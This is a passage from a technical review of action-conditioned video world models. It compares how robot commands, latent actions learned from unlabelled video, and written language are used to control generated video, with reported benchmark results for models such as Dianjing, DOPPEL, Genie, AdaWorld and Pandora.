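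Researchers can't easily solve the problem by pooling data from different robots, because each embodiment (the particular body that carries out an action) has its own command format. The two robots that Wang, Chen and colleagues use take commands of 52 and 14 numbers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hydra-0* that joint angles directly encode one robot's structure. Commands that specify the hand's position are easier to share, but two robots can move their elbows quite differently to put a hand in the same place, and the video has to show the elbows too.

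Labelled data is also expensive, because someone has to run a robot to collect it. In *Vid2World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that collecting labelled data from more fields doesn't remove this cost. They would rather use the scarce robot data to teach a pretrained video generator what the commands mean.

### Adapting a passive video model

Huang, Wu and colleagues began with DynamiCrafter, an image-to-video model with over a billion parameters, and first had to stop later frames from influencing earlier ones. In the attention layers a mask is enough. The convolutions over time are harder, because each one adds up weighted features from the previous, current and next frames, and deleting the next frame discards part of what the layer has learned. Their solution assumes that features change roughly in a straight line, so that the next feature z₁ is about 2z₀ − z₋₁. Substituting this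 into the layer's sum gives:

w₋₁z₋₁ + w₀z₀ + w₁z₁ ≈ (w₋₁ − w₁)z₋₁ + (w₀ + 2w₁)z₀

The layer now needs only the past and the present, and it starts out behaving much as it did before.

The model then receives one action per frame. In training, the researchers randomly remove some actions, so the network learns to predict with and without them. During generation they compute both predictions and exaggerate the difference:

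guided prediction = (1 + λ) · (prediction with the action) − λ · (prediction without it)

A larger λ makes the video respond more strongly to the latest command.

On recordings of a real robot arm, *Vid2World* reports a score of 18.5 on FVD, which measures how far generated videos are from real ones (lower is better). Plain fine-tuning of the same base model on actions scored 24.2. The fine-tuned model matched the true frames slightly better (25.6 decibels against 24.6), but it generates the whole clip at once and so can't be used interactively. In a smaller comparison, removing the guidance raised FVD from 22.4 to 28.6. The same recipe worked for *Counter-Strike*, with an FVD of 106.6 against 368.5 for DIAMOND.

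These scores mostly measure how the video looks. In a more direct test, Huang, Wu and colleagues took three versions of a drawer-closing policy, from early, middle and late in its training, and ran each inside the model. People judged whether the drawer closed, and the success rates closely tracked the real ones. This is a good sign, but one drawer task with three policies of very different skill is an easy test.

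### From three numbers to 48

EgoWM, the method in *Walk through Paintings*, handles both a wheeled robot with three degrees of freedom and a humanoid with 25. For the humanoid, it supplies the starting pose as well as the commands, because the robot's head camera shows little of its body.

The EgoWM paper measures control separately from picture quality by outlining objects in the first frame and tracking the outlines through the real and generated videos. The score is the average overlap between the real and generated outlines, out of 100. After four seconds of wheeled navigation, the best EgoWM variant scored 55.2, against 33.4 for Navigation World Models, a specialised design from another group. For humanoid navigation, the best score was only 34.4. The same network without video pretraining scored 21.6, so pretraining on passive footage helps even when the commands are complicated.

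The researchers also used EgoWM to choose actions. They sampled many command sequences, generated a video for each, and kept the sequences whose last frame looked most like a goal image. On four humanoid tasks, people who watched the generated videos judged between 60% and 100% of the chosen plans successful, but no robot carried out the plans. The model also sometimes showed correct commands failing. The researchers replayed recorded demonstrations in EgoWM that should have succeeded every time, and they succeeded in all cases on two tasks, in 94% on a third, and in only 75% on the fourth, picking an object from a pile.

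EgoWM's most striking examples start from paintings. Given commands recorded on a real humanoid, it generates a robot arm picking up an apple in a painted scene. As with GameFactory's *Minecraft* controls, the commands still work in scenes that look unlike the training footage.

*Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* (Bai, Tran and colleagues, 2025) had already used people as the embodiment. Its model, PEVA, predicts what a person will see from how that person moves. Each action has 48 numbers, three for the movement of the pelvis and three for the rotation of each of 15 upper-body joints. The training data pairs first-person video with motion capture. Because a reach or a bend takes seconds, the model trains on 16 frames drawn from a 32-second window, along with the time between frames.

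PEVA scored 0.193 two seconds ahead on DreamSim, which measures perceived difference from the true frame, against 0.202 for the network design behind Navigation World Models (lower is better). It also did slightly better on clips of single movements, such as raising the left hand. In longer rollouts, PEVA's DreamSim score rose from 0.178 after one second to 0.390 after 16.

The model accepts 48 numbers, but its planning results fall well short of controlling them all. Bai and colleagues searched for movements of only one arm, which left 12 numbers, and assumed that the arm moved steadily in one direction. Even so, one plan lowered the arm by the wrong amount, and in another the hand reached towards a kettle but didn't quite grab it. They call these results preliminary, and the examples support that description.

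### One format for two robots

Wang, Chen and colleagues asked how little training a very strong video model needs. They froze MiniMax H3, a general video generator with 33 billion parameters, and trained about 114 million added parameters (0.34% of the total) on about 65 hours of video from two kinds of two-armed robot. They call the result Dianjing, after a Chinese idiom about bringing a painted dragon to life by dotting its eyes.

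They convert both robots' joint commands into one format by calculating where each robot's hands should go. Fourteen numbers describe the change in each hand's position, rotation and gripper opening since the last step. Another 16 give the absolute values, with four numbers for each rotation instead of three. All 30 numbers enter through the noise-level pathway. The new layers start at zero, so at first they leave H3's output unchanged.

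The biggest improvement after the commands themselves came from changing the training schedule. A video model sets the layout and motion while the latent is still almost pure noise, and fills in the appearance later. H3 is already good at appearance, so the researchers put more than half of the training signal at noise levels of 90% or higher. They scored each step out of 100 on validation episodes from WorldOracle, averaging the correctness of physical states, the position of interactions and the picture quality around them.

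| Version | All episodes | Episodes driven by a policy |
|---|---|---|
| H3 unchanged | 24.5 | 30.4 |
| Trained on robot video without commands | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Commands added | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Training moved to high noise | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Last latents of each chunk passed to the next | 63.3 | 66.8 |

The best support for this view in this group of studies comes from episodes in which a policy drove the robot. Adding commands raised the score by 26 points on those episodes, compared with 6 to 17 points on episodes with human operators. A likely reason is that people usually finish the task, so a model can often predict the ending from the scene. A policy's mistakes are less predictable, so the model needs the commands as well.

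On the official test, Dianjing came first on four of five tracks. Its lead was clear for one robot (70.7 against 63.0) and negligible for the other (73.5 against 73.2). DreamDojo, which used 44,700 hours of data, scored 51.1 and 52.2 on the same tracks. The comparison somewhat favours Dianjing, because its 65 hours don't include what H3 had already learned, and because the earlier robot models, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues, started from generators with at most 14 billion parameters. A strong general model can evidently replace a lot of robot footage, but nobody has shown that more of it wouldn't help H3.

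A simulator can follow arm commands accurately and still show the wrong result. In one episode, a robot hangs up a yellow towel and then a pink one. GE-Sim 2.0, a rival model, moved the arms as commanded but left the yellow towel on the table, while Dianjing showed both towels hanging. Elsewhere, Dianjing also puts objects in slightly wrong positions, and these errors grow over long rollouts, where its test scores fall to about 55.

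### Drawing the command into the picture

*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) says that raw commands don't show where in the image the arm will appear, and that they make the video model learn both how the commands move the robot and how the scene responds. How commands move the robot differs from robot to robot, but engineers can calculate it. *World Action Planner* (2026) adds that mixing the two makes it harder to generalise to new actions. Both papers therefore show the video model pictures of the robot's upcoming movement.

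Li and colleagues draw the movement as a set of moving points, which they call action flow. A candidate command first goes through the robot's controller in a physics simulator, which works out the joint angles qₜ at each time t. The position of a point on the robot in the image is then:

xₜ = π(K · C · T(qₜ) · X)

X is the point's fixed position on one part of the robot, and T(qₜ) moves that part to where the joint angles put it. C converts the result to the camera's viewpoint, and K and π project it to a pixel. The video model copies the visual features at each point's starting pixel along the point's path, which gives it a rough guide to what should appear where.

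The format does not depend on any particular robot. For training videos without camera data or a model of the robot, tracking software can recover the paths from the footage, and this also works for human hands. Li and colleagues could therefore train on 2,200 hours of video from single robot arms, pairs of arms, handheld grippers and people.

Their headline result is 90.4% less error in the robot's motion and 60.2% less in the motion of objects than a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 that takes ordinary hand commands. But this comparison also changes the video model. When both versions use Cosmos 2.5, the robot error falls by about 60%, from 34.3 pixels to 13.8, and the object error falls by about 53%, from 13.2 to 6.3.

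The object error is the more informative of the two, because the input already shows where the robot should go. Two general video models that follow drawn paths, neither trained on this robot data, each had a robot error under 5 pixels but an object error above 21 pixels. Tracing the arm's path is fairly easy for such models, but predicting how the arm affects everything else is hard. Li and colleagues also found that it can be unclear in a generated video whether the gripper has secured an object, and they suggest adding depth, touch and force sensing.

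Image-based controls also lose information. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (DreamX Team, 2026) notes that they show where motion appears but don't directly preserve each arm's path in three dimensions. Its model uses both the location of the motion and the 3D path. It represents each hand's position and rotation as a matrix and applies the matrix inside attention, so the information passed between two moments depends on how the hand moved between them. Separate parts of the attention layer handle the left and right arms, which should stop the model from moving the wrong one. The model gets the location from optical flow, a map of the robot's motion across the image. *FlowWAM* (2026) also represents actions as optical flow.

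During training, the DreamX Team also gives extra weight to errors on the handled object, because a small object otherwise counts for little beside a large, still background. On 12 August 2026, DreamX-Phi ranked first of 31 entries in the video track of WorldArena 2.0, a robot benchmark. It led overall by only half a point (60.65 against 60.13), but it scored 57.2 on the accuracy of the robot's path, against 49.8 for the better of its two closest rivals. The team did not test the components separately, so it is unclear how much of this comes from the matrices.

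The benchmark's second track trains a policy inside each world model, then tests it in a conventional simulator on one task, adjusting a bottle. The policy trained in DreamX-Phi succeeded 67.2% of the time. IRASim, an older model, scored almost 16 points lower on video, but its policy's success rate was 61.3%, only 5.9 points lower.

*Render the Robot, Generate the World* (Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues, 2026) presents DOPPEL, a model that renders the robot's whole body along its planned path from the camera's viewpoint. It also keeps the numerical commands, because a single camera view doesn't always show whether a gripper is open. One set of weights covers eight embodiments, including three single arms, a humanoid and human hands, with no label identifying which body is being controlled.

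DOPPEL's frames were 1.0 decibel closer to the true frames than those of an EgoWM-style model given numbers alone, and 1.2 decibels closer in new settings. Part of this gain comes from the extra training data; with the same data for both models, the average gain is about 0.8 decibels. In examples where the numbers-only model moved the arm but left the object on the table, DOPPEL showed the object being lifted. Adding footage of people and other robots improved predictions for the original three arms on four of six tests, which suggests that some knowledge of how objects respond carries over between bodies. However, all eight bodies appeared in training, so the results don't show that DOPPEL can handle a new one.

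Drawing requires an accurate model of the robot and the camera's position. Many datasets don't record that position, and Jangir and colleagues had to recover it for more than 45,000 demonstrations. Wang, Chen and colleagues avoided this work. When they added drawn paths to an early version of Dianjing, the score fell by 1.5 points. But they drew the paths on a fixed canvas in the robot's own coordinates, not over the camera's view, so they did not test the main advantage of the drawings used by Li and Jangir's teams.

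### The commanded path and the path the robot took

Drawing a path also requires choosing between the positions the arm was commanded to reach and those it actually reached. These differ when, for example, the arm pushes against a heavy box. The positions it reached already contain some information about the outcome, so Wang, Chen and colleagues use only the commanded ones.

Li and colleagues tested policy evaluation by replaying the recorded paths of 300 episodes from five policies. A person who did not know which policy was which judged the generated videos. The resulting success rates correlated with the reference rates at 0.96 and differed by 5.7 percentage points on average. The agreement is impressive, but a gripper that closes on an object stops sooner than one that closes on air, so the recorded motion may have contained information about whether the grasp succeeded. The policies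 also never saw the generated frames, so they never had to react to the model's mistakes.

DOPPEL likewise takes the joints' path as given. Jangir and colleagues acknowledge that lower-level commands would require the model to account for uncertainty in how the robot executes them. For now, a controller or physics simulator outside the video model often does that part of the simulation.

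## The view that actions should be learned from unlabelled video

Almost all video lacks the action labels that game and robot models need, and existing labels differ from one game or robot to the next. Some researchers therefore want to learn the action space itself from unlabelled video. They reason that an action appears as a change between frames, so a network that learns to describe such changes briefly should learn a set of actions that applies across different bodies.

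A latent action model has two parts, which train together. An inverse model g compares the present state s with the next one and outputs a code z. A forward model p then has to predict the next state from the past and the code:

zₜ = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

predicted sₜ₊₁ = p(s₀, …, sₜ, zₜ)

The training loss is the difference between the predicted and the real next state. After training, a user can supply z directly, so the inverse model is no longer needed. The weak point is that the inverse model's input includes the frame that the forward model has to predict, so the design has to prevent z from simply encoding that frame.

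### Genie's eight buttons

Google DeepMind's original Genie, the predecessor of Genie 2, was the first well-known system of this kind at scale. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps. An encoder receives all the frames so far plus the next one, and outputs a vector. The system replaces this vector with the nearest of eight entries in a codebook, a fixed table of learned vectors. A decoder then has to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen entry.

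A choice among eight entries carries three bits of information, too few to describe a frame of 14,400 pixels. The code therefore lowers the error most by encoding what can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, this is mainly what the player's character does next.

A separate, much larger network learns to generate good-quality frames from the same codes. During play, the encoder and decoder are no longer used, and the player picks a code from 0 to 7. Nobody knows in advance what each code does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. In their examples, the codes meant left, right, jump and do nothing, and kept these meanings when play began from a sketch or a photograph. A smaller model trained on robot video, without the robots' commands, had codes for down, up and left.

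Genie generated about one frame a second and had a memory of 16 frames, so it was barely playable. The best evidence that its codes represent actions comes from an agent trained to play *CoinRun*, a game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. Bruce and colleagues used Genie's encoder to label expert play with codes and trained the agent to predict the expert's next code. They then used 200 expert samples with real button presses to build a table translating codes into buttons. The agent solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. Since the table does not depend on what is on the screen, each code must have represented roughly the same action throughout the game. Platform games are a favourable case, though, because one character with a few moves causes much of the change on screen.

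### How much a code should carry

If the code can hold too much information, the encoder can pass the whole next frame to the decoder. The prediction is then perfect, but the code specifies only that frame and is useless in any other scene. If it can hold too little, many different changes share a code, and the model fills in the missing details with whatever usually happens. Bruce and colleagues found some benefit from using more than eight codes, but the model became harder to play.

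Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWorld*, replaced the codebook with a continuous code, whose width they could adjust gradually. Their encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the system draws z at random from that range. The loss is:

loss = prediction error + β · KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal distribution)

The KL term measures how far the code's distribution is from the same standard bell curve for every pair of frames. A large β pushes the codes towards pure noise. Lowering β let the codes be more precise and made different actions easier to tell apart, but the codes for the same action in two environments became less similar.

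AdaWorld was trained on about two billion frames from 1,016 game environments and four public video datasets. It transfers an action by extracting the action's codes from a demonstration video and applying them to the first frame of another scene. Four volunteers judged whether the action had carried over. They accepted 70.5% of AdaWorld's transfers on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 3.5% for a version with eight discrete codes. On clips of people handling everyday objects, the rates were 61.5% and 21.5%. Eight codes are evidently too few for a robot arm, although these results don't rule out a larger codebook. Averaging AdaWorld's continuous codes for two movements also produced a movement that combined them.

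### Uncontrolled internet video

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, tried larger codebooks, with up to 32,768 entries, on much messier data. They used YouTube videos, in which cars drive into view, people dance and leaves move in the wind. Their model predicts the features that V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder from Meta, extracts from each frame, and a separate decoder turns these predictions into pictures that people can inspect. They compared codebooks with two kinds of continuous code, one limited by noise, as in AdaWorld, and the other by a penalty that favours codes with only a few large numbers.

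Both kinds of continuous code could capture a man walking into a room, while the codebook version showed something closer to a blob. The continuous codes did not reproduce the exact colour of his shirt, which suggests that they encode something more abstract than pixels.

Garrido and colleagues then spliced the start of one video to the end of another. The model's error more than doubled with every kind of code, which suggests that the codes could not carry a whole new frame. To test transfer, they applied the codes from video A to video B, inferred the codes again from the generated result, and applied those to A. With the widest sparse codes, the error on videos of human activity rose only from 0.19 to 0.24. In one example, the codes from a video of a man walking left made a flying ball stop in the air and move left.

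The ball moved because these codes depend on position in the picture. When the target video had two people, only the person nearest the original walker's position started to move. The videos have no body in common, so the code amounts to "whatever is here moves left". This lets motion transfer between very different objects, but a user can't rely on the code to pick out a particular person who has moved elsewhere.

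The training footage also limits what the codes can produce. When a model trained only on robot video received the code for a person entering a room, it generated a robot arm entering instead.

### Starting from a pretrained video encoder

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OnlyAct*, argue that models don't need to learn actions from scratch, because encoders such as V-JEPA 2 have already learned a lot about motion. They feed V-JEPA 2 two frames as a very short clip, average its output and reduce the result to 640 numbers. Even without further training, these numbers predicted real actions better on average than the codes of two latent action models. The numbers also contained much more information about the scene than the codes did.

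To remove the scene without a bottleneck, Li and colleagues use contrastive training, which pulls some codes together and pushes others apart. They find the moving region in a pair of frames, cut it out and paste it in a new position onto the background of another scene. This gives a second pair with the same motion in different surroundings. Another moment from the original video gives a third pair, with the same surroundings and probably a different action. For a code a and its matching code a⁺, the loss is essentially:

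loss = −log [ exp(a · a⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(a · z / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other codes in the training batch, including the one from the same video, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The encoder can lower this loss only by making a resemble a⁺ more than it resembles the rest, and encoding the background does not help it do that.

The first score in the table is the share of variation in real actions that a linear formula can predict from the code, averaged over 12 datasets. The second is the error when a decoder rebuilds the next frame from the code alone, and a higher error means that the code reveals less of the scene. The third compares the direction of motion in a generated LIBERO video with that in the demonstration. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

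| Source of the codes | Action information | Error when rebuilding the scene | Direction after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaWorld, retrained | 0.067 | 0.293 | 0.162 |
| DreamDojo, retrained | 0.211 | 0.299 | 0.803 |
| V-JEPA 2, unchanged | 0.347 | 0.275 | not tested |
| OnlyAct | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0.917 |

OnlyAct's codes hold more than twice as much information about the action as those of the best latent action model, and about as little about the scene. This is good evidence that a tight bottleneck isn't the only way to separate action from scene. The comparison of methods is less conclusive. Li and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2 and AdaWorld on the same 168,000 pairs of frames they used for OnlyAct, but V-JEPA 2 had already been trained on a vast amount of video, and AdaWorld was designed for two billion frames. The retrained AdaWorld transferred motion slightly worse than a model given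 no action (0.162 against 0.186), which is hard to reconcile with its original results.

*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) uses one pretrained video world model both to infer the codes and to generate video from them.

### Attaching real controls

The learned codes still have to be matched to a player's controls, so that the W key means forward, and a small set of labelled clips makes this easy. Gao and colleagues run the encoder on 100 samples of each key press, average the resulting codes, and feed in that average whenever someone presses the key. For continuous commands, they train a small network to convert each command into a code. Training one for a driving dataset took less than 30 seconds on a single processor.

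They tested AdaWorld by using it to plan moves in four simple games. With averaged codes and no further training, its plans reached the goal 44.8% of the time, and brief fine-tuning raised this to 56.7%. A model with the same design but no action codes in pretraining reached 26.0% after fine-tuning, no better than random moves. Planning with the real game instead of a model reached 80.7%. In simulated robot tasks, AdaWorld succeeded at pushing objects 63.5% of the time, against 17.5% for the model without codes, but its success rates on the five other tasks were between 5% and 29%.

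The advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With one minute of labelled first-person video, *Olaf-World* had a camera rotation error of 0.47, compared with 1.28 for the same video model trained directly on the real controls. With two hours, the errors were 0.38 and 0.45.

Garrido and colleagues mapped a robot arm's commands to codes learned only from YouTube videos. Their converter also needs the current view, because the right code depends on where the arm is in the picture. When it received only the command, it produced a code for no movement. In a test of short reaching movements, the planned position missed the target by 0.10 metres, compared with 0.15 for a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on real robot commands and 0.05 for the best model trained on such commands. Plans that used the narrowest noisy codes missed by 0.49 metres. These errors were measured by comparing planned movements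 with recorded ones, and no robot carried out the plans. Still, a model that learned from YouTube came close to models trained on labelled robot data.

*DreamDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robots on a much larger scale, using latent actions as stand-in labels for first-person human video.

### Separating the action from everything else that changes

The most serious objection is that the training loss does not distinguish changes caused by the action from other changes. If a hand moves, the camera shakes and someone walks past, a code that describes all three will predict the next frame best. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses a simplified linear model and finds that it performs principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data varies most. The model recovers the action perfectly if only the action causes change and the code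 has enough dimensions. But if a crowd in the background changes the picture more than the robot does, the code can describe the crowd instead of the robot's action.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain why this is hard to avoid. The forward model receives information about a new background only through the code, so encoding the background there lowers the loss. They tested an existing latent action model on robot recordings and on copies in which software had substituted a different robot making the same movement. They inferred a code from an original frame followed by a substituted one, then applied it to the original frame. If the code held only the movement, the model should have shown the original robot in its new position, but it mostly showed the substitute.

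This is compatible with the splicing test by Garrido and colleagues, because a code too small to hold a whole new scene can still hold the look of a new robot. Garrido and colleagues also predict features instead of pixels, so storing appearance in the codes helps prediction less.

A tighter bottleneck doesn't necessarily help. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated walking and running figures, with videos playing behind them and a shaking camera. They argue that when the code is small, the background may be the easiest thing to encode. After they widened the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 and stopped predicting pixels, among other changes, the codes matched the real actions eight times better. But agents trained on these codes did only slightly better than agents trained on the few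 available action labels alone. Using labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes raised the agents' performance 4.2-fold, to 44% of what an agent with every label achieved.

Later work has found substitutes for action labels. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf segmentation model to find the actor and counts prediction errors only on the actor's pixels. This matched the performance of the method with labels. *EgoLAM* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with first-person video, where a cup can move across the picture because a hand pushes it or because the camera wearer turns. It gives the forward model the camera's motion separately and trains the code to match measured wrist movements. Robot policies pretrained on these codes succeeded in 79.4% of LIBERO trials, 9.8 percentage points more than with the best alternative codes. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action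 Modeling* (2026) instead learns a compact description of the actor along with the codes.

Most of these methods need some outside indication of who or what is acting, which weakens the original claim that video alone is enough. That indication is easy to provide for one robot on a table but much harder for a street scene. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) adds that a single code isn't enough when several entities act at once, and points to models that use several codes for each change. OnlyAct does not separate the actor from the camera. Li and colleagues count camera movement as part of the action, and their cut-and-paste method works only when the camera is still.

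Even with better separation, a code inferred from effects can't register an action that had no effect. Gao and colleagues noticed this when a player pressed forward against an obstacle and the picture hardly changed, though the label was "forward". Conversely, the code for a successful grasp may include the cup's rise, so it can reveal the outcome just as a robot's recorded path can.

### Different scenes and missing names

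Even a code that contains only the action may mean different things in different scenes. *Olaf-World* attributes this to a training loss that never compares clips with each other. Walking forward could be one direction in the space of codes in a forest and another in a city, and every prediction would still be correct. The paper's solution relies on actions having visible effects. A frozen video encoder measures how its features change over a clip, and training aligns the average code with the direction of that change.

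*Olaf-World* tested whether its action codes carry over between viewpoints by training a simple classifier to recognise eight controls from the codes of first-person video, then applying it to third-person video. The classifier scored 0.63 out of 1, against 0.48 with AdaWorld's codes. It scored 0.81 within first-person video, so the codes are far from fully aligned across the two views. Most of the remaining errors confused looking left with looking right, because the same control changes the picture differently when the camera sits behind a character.

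Finally, the codes have no names. A user can easily try out eight unnamed buttons but can't explore a space of 128 continuous numbers that way. Picking codes at random doesn't work well either, because Garrido and colleagues found that when codes were wide enough to be expressive, random samples looked quite unlike real ones. Gao and colleagues can group similar codes into a short list of buttons, but someone still has to find out what each button does. Otherwise a user needs a video of the desired action or a set of labelled controls. Labelled controls make the model usable but restrict the user to the listed actions, even if the model has learned codes for many more. Words can also name actions, and they already accompany a great deal of video.

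## The view that actions should be written in language

In games, each action is a key press, and in robotics it is a list of numbers, but people normally describe what they want done in words. Some researchers therefore want users to be able to type an action, such as "fold the letter", and have the video model show what follows.

### The case for words

One argument for writing actions in language is that users aren't limited to a fixed list of commands, and a model may be able to combine words that it learned separately. If its training clips show people opening doors and closing drawers, "open the drawer" is a new combination of familiar parts. Whether a model can follow such new combinations has to be tested.

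Unlike joint angles, the same words can also describe an action for different robot bodies. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the example "grasp the red cup and lift it vertically", which makes sense for both a two-fingered gripper and a humanoid. If both robots' recordings have such labels, one model can learn from both.

The last argument is that a video generator trained on captions has already learned to associate words, but not bare numbers, with what appears in a video. The Qwen Team encode each instruction with a frozen model trained on text and images. They argue that this model's general knowledge, for example that robot arms are rigid, helps keep the arms from bending in the video.

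The drawback is that a sentence leaves much of the action unspecified. An instruction to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf fits both a firm grip and a missed one, as Wang, Chen and colleagues pointed out when arguing for motor commands. The Qwen Team's claim that such an instruction implicitly contains the complete sequence of actions is therefore too strong.

### UniSim and Pandora

*Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes UniSim, an early model of this kind that was trained on both words and numbers. A text encoder turns a phrase such as "open the drawer" into vectors, and the researchers append the robot's low-level controls to them if the dataset has them.

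Much of the work went into finding actions in data that lacked explicit ones. Yang and colleagues took labels meant for training activity classifiers on video and reused them as written actions. They cut panoramic scans of buildings into short camera movements and labelled them with phrases like "turn left". They treated a photograph captioned "a person walking" as a one-frame video, with the caption as the action.

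Given one picture of a kitchen, UniSim could show a person cutting carrots, washing their hands or picking up a bowl, depending on the text. Over a sequence of eight instructions, an orange and a can stayed in the drawers where they had been put earlier. A version trained only on general internet data failed at this kind of object handling, so ordinary captions weren't enough for a model of that generation.

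Yang and colleagues also trained a policy on 10,000 generated sequences in which a robot rearranged blocks. After five instructions, the policy had reduced the blocks' distance from their targets by 34%, compared with at most 11% for a policy trained on the original, shorter recordings.

Two smaller findings bear on the case for writing actions in language. When the text was only "put cup", UniSim generated cups of various colours in various places, which is useful for training a robot but unhelpful to someone with a particular cup in mind. A shared vocabulary also evidently did not make the datasets fully interchangeable. On a navigation dataset with only 700 examples, UniSim carried out actions better when the researchers put the dataset's name in front of each instruction, but such labels made the model worse in other settings.

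*Pandora* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses free text instead of numbers for all actions. It joins a seven-billion-parameter language model to DynamiCrafter, the video model that Vid2World adapts to numerical commands. The language model takes the text of the next action and an encoding of the previous clip. A small adapter converts its output into the kind of vectors that DynamiCrafter normally takes from its own text encoder. DynamiCrafter then generates 16 frames, continuing from the last four frames of the previous clip, and the user can type another sentence.

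Xiang and colleagues trained Pandora to respond to these sentences using 1.2 million clips with descriptions of what changes in each. *CoinRun* was the only two-dimensional game in the training clips, yet its movement commands also worked in examples from other two-dimensional games. The researchers give no success rates, and they show cases where Pandora failed to follow an instruction or generated video that broke physical laws.

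The model also learned control easily where a simulator supplied exact descriptions. It needed much more training to learn control from the noisier captions that a language model had written for public videos. This weakens the idea that text labels take almost no effort to obtain, because captions that describe movement precisely are less common than captioned video in general.

### An agent's action and an event in the world

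Pandora's training data included "turn right for 60 degrees" and "Change the weather to Sunset", and the model treats both as actions, but a person in the scene can do only the first. The effect of an agent's action depends on where the agent is and what the agent can do. For example, reaching for a cup from the other side of the room achieves nothing. An event, such as a change in the weather, can happen even if nobody in the scene is able to cause it.

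The difference matters most when an agent is learning inside the model. With a for the agent's action and e for an event, the model predicts:

p(next frames | past frames, a, e)

The agent's policy should choose only a. If it could also write e, it could get through a locked door by typing that the door is open, without learning anything about keys.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates a world for a user to explore in real time, at 24 frames per second. The user moves with navigation controls and types separate text prompts for what the announcement calls "promptable world events", which change the weather or introduce objects and characters.

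The researchers tested Genie 3 with an agent, SIMA, giving it a goal in each generated world. SIMA sent only navigation actions to Genie 3, which received no information about the goal. Text could put a new object in front of SIMA, but SIMA could not use text to pick it up. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a "limited action space" among the model's limitations because the agent does not necessarily perform the events that text prompts.

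Events are still useful to people who train or test agents. The abstract of *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS keynote, presents them as a way to model counterfactuals. A researcher could run the same walk through a forest twice, drop a tree across the path in one run, and compare what the agent does in each.

### Writing what a character does

Later models began to use text for the character's own actions. Tencent's Hunyuan-GameCraft-2, from November 2025, accepts typed instructions such as "draw a torch" as well as keys and mouse movements, and runs at 16 frames a second. *Hunyuan-GameCraft-2* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as an action by "an explicit agent" that changes the environment, but it also counts snowfall and the sudden appearance of a dragon as interactions, although no agent in the scene causes either.

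Game recordings contain too few clear examples of such instructions, so Tang and colleagues generated more. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, uses a starting frame to expand a short instruction into a detailed prompt for that scene. A video generator then produces the clip. For changes shown from a fixed camera, such as snow settling, an image editor first creates the final frame. This is much cheaper than filming, but GameCraft-2 therefore learns some causes and effects from other models' output, which may be wrong.

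The researchers tested their model with InterBench, in which a vision-language model judges the videos. The table gives the share of videos in which the requested change at least began.

| Kind of instruction | GameCraft-2 | Best of three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the environment | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Action by a character | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Appearance of a person, animal or vehicle | 0.94 | 0.87 |

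GameCraft-2 leads the other three models by the most on characters' actions, which suggests that the extra training helped most there. But the other three are ordinary image-to-video models, and the test uses only 20 kinds of instruction, a small sample for an interface that Tang and colleagues call open-ended. GameCraft-2 also succeeded with some instructions that its own training data lacked, such as taking out a phone. However, the underlying video model's training data probably included phones, which weakens the evidence that GameCraft-2 learned new actions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model handles single steps with immediate effects but not tasks that need planning.

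LingBot-World, the open model described in *Advancing Open-source World Models* in January 2026, returned to a division of control closer to Genie 3's. Keys and camera rotation control movement, while text changes the whole scene to winter or pixel art, or adds fireworks over a castle. One of the three kinds of caption in its training data leaves out all movement, so that the model learns motion from the controls rather than the words. According to the paper, the model mostly handles navigation and basic movement, and has trouble with a specific target, such as one cup on a cluttered table.

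Version 2.0 followed in July 2026 with attacks, archery and spells. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* that each chunk of video has its own caption, and that the camera's position enters separately as numbers. A vision-language model called the director uses the current frame to generate possible next events and assigns each one to a key. Two keys trigger actions by the character and two trigger changes in the environment. Users can also assign their own sentences to the number keys. In one example, the player controls an eagle and has assigned a steep dive to one key and an approaching storm to another. Each key press stands for a whole sentence, so the player can act as quickly as a keyboard allows without being limited to a list of actions fixed in advance.

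For finer control, tracking software follows individual objects. The player can select one and choose an action for it, such as turning a football over in the character's hands. The director then works out how the object should change and passes a description to the video model.

This arrangement moves part of the simulation into the language model. If a player pushes a door, the language model, as director, decides whether it opens, and the video model draws the result. Such a system may well be better at cause and effect than a video model alone, but its successes are not evidence that the video model has learned how doors work. Gao and colleagues still see characters and objects pass through one another, which they attribute to the model learning motion purely from pixels.

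In a comparison table, Gao and colleagues list their model's range of written interaction as "infinite" and Genie 3's as "few", but they don't report testing how often the model carries out an instruction. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), an independent benchmark, evaluates version 2.0 using only navigation and camera commands. Among five models tested with the camera behind a character, version 2.0 had the best visual score and the second-worst memory score. The low memory score is consistent with Gao and colleagues' report that the model tends to generate a place anew when the player returns to it.

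### Genie 4 and the planner behind it

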